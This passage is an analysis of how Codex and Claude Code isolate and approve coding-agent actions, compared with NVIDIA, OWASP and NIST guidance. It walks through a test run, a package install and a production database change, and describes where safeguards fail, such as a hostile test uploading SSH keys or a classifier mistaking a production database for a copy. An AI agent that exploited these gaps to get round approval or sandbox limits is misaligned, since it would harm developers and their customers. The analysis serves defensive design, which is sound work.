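Neither Codex nor Claude Code fully follows NVIDIA's advice. NVIDIA specifies manual approval, but in Codex a model reviewer gives approval in the user's place. In the May version of Claude Code's sandbox, a user could permanently allow a new network address. Auto mode now allows the address in the sandbox for one command at a time, which is closer to NVIDIA's advice.

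### OWASP and NIST

NVIDIA calls some of its recommended controls mandatory, but no other organization has to follow them. OWASP's guidance, also voluntary, recommends running coding agents in a container, virtual machine, restricted shell or temporary cloud workspace, with no network access when the task does not need it. It also recommends short-lived credentials for the current task and limits on memory, processor time and disk space.

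OWASP relies on judgement for packages and finished code. It says developers should check whether an AI-suggested package exists, how old it is and who maintains it before installing it. It suggests automatically blocking very new packages and keeping a list of approved ones. It also advises against deploying AI-generated code that no person has reviewed and approved. Isolation limits what the agent can do while it works, and a person decides whether its code is good enough to use.

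The advice against automatic approval is less strict. OWASP warns against using it on "untrusted or unfamiliar codebases", so developers have to judge which projects to trust. A familiar project can still contain a stranger's bug report or a compromised package, so familiarity is a weak reason to relax the limits.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined isolation and approval before coding agents existed. Its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), includes an optional control, "code execution in protected environments", for executable code that comes with little or no warranty, or without its source code. An organisation that adopts the control runs such code only in a confined physical or virtual machine, and only after a designated person has explicitly approved it.

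US federal agencies must choose controls from this catalogue, but NIST leaves this control out of its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so it is required only if an agency adds it. The control does not mention AI, although an agency could reasonably treat a model as a source that offers no warranty.

### Three actions under each arrangement

Suppose a developer using either Codex or Claude Code, with the defaults in the table, asks the agent to add a feature to an online shop. The agent runs the project's tests, installs a new package and then changes the production database, which holds real customers' orders.

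In Codex, `npm test` runs in the sandbox without anyone judging whether it is safe. If a test contains hostile code, it can damage the developer's uncommitted work and read files elsewhere on the computer, but it cannot send them out directly. It could still print a password, which would then enter the conversation and reach the model provider.

In Claude Code, the classifier judges `npm test` unless the developer has a standing rule that allows it. The command looks routine, so the classifier will probably approve it, and the tests will then run with the developer's full access. A hostile test could read the developer's SSH keys and upload them. Turning on the sandbox would block the upload unless the command could still reach an address that could receive the keys.

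The new package comes from a registry on the internet, so Codex's sandbox blocks the installation and Codex asks for approval. The developer or the reviewer then has to judge the package. If the approval lets the command leave the sandbox, any installation script in the package also runs with ordinary access. Keeping the installation in the sandbox and allowing connections only to the registry would be safer. The package could still damage the project, and perhaps nobody would have checked it, so OWASP's checks on its age and maintainer would still be useful.

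The cloud version of Codex separates installation from the agent's work. A setup phase has network access and installs the dependencies the developer specified. Codex then removes the secrets that setup used and, by default, turns the network off before the agent starts. This works well for packages the developer knows about in advance, but not for one the agent chooses halfway through the task.

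Claude Code's classifier has an exception for packages that the project already declares, but it has to judge the installation of a new package from the command and the conversation. If it approves the installation with the sandbox off, any installation script runs with the developer's full access. With the sandbox on, the classifier can let that command alone reach the registry's address, while the file limits stay in place.

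Isolation gives the least protection for the database. In Codex, the command has to leave the sandbox or get network access, so the developer or reviewer decides whether to allow it. The sandbox blocks the command whether or not anyone recognises the production database, but the approver has to recognise it to make a good decision. Once the command can connect, the sandbox does not limit what it does to the orders. If the developer has already turned on unrestricted network access, the change can run without a review.

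Claude Code's classifier blocks production migrations (changes to a database's structure) by default. The developer can usually lift the block by naming the specific change. However, the command may be just `npm run migrate`, with the database's address stored in a settings file. The classifier does not receive what the agent read from that file, so it might misclassify the production database as a test copy.

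In both cases, the damage depends mainly on what the database account can do. OWASP advises keeping production credentials out of the development environment. The agent could then write the change and test it on a copy of the database, and a person or a separate release system would apply it after review. If the agent has to make the change itself, an account that can add a column but not delete tables would limit the damage, as would a backup the agent can't reach.

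### Anthropic's default and Willison's objection

Anthropic defends auto mode mainly by comparing it with how people handle prompts. It also argues that anything that needs network or host access breaks a sandbox's isolation, and that auto mode takes much less maintenance. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing engineers to turn off the checks.

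Anthropic also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. This is weak evidence, because some blocks may be mistakes. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured in March, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include at least one block. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users in business accounts submit about 25% more code changes for review, but people who choose auto mode may already have been more active.

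Auto mode has also become stricter about sending data out. The classifier should now never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for them. To carry out these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This could have stopped the upload in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the instructions came from the user, but the classifier must still detect that a command will send data out.

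Willison prefers model approval to constant prompts, but he still wants to limit what agents can reach because of attacks like the malicious `fetch-model-files` tool in his example. In August, he resolved to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes that Willison released in November with the company Prime Radiant. They work with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi, and run every command in a Linux sandbox that can reach only the folders and network addresses the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses a virtual machine. If an agent ran `fetch-model-files` in one of these sandboxes, the tool could not read SSH keys stored outside the allowed folders. It could still send a password from the project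 folder to an allowed address that accepted uploads.

Willison also wants to make smaller, less capable models safer to run. These models may be worse at resisting planted instructions, but a sandbox's limits do not depend on that resistance. Anthropic's documentation supports using auto mode and a sandbox together, so the two positions are compatible. The positions differ on whether model approval is enough for a user who never changes the settings.
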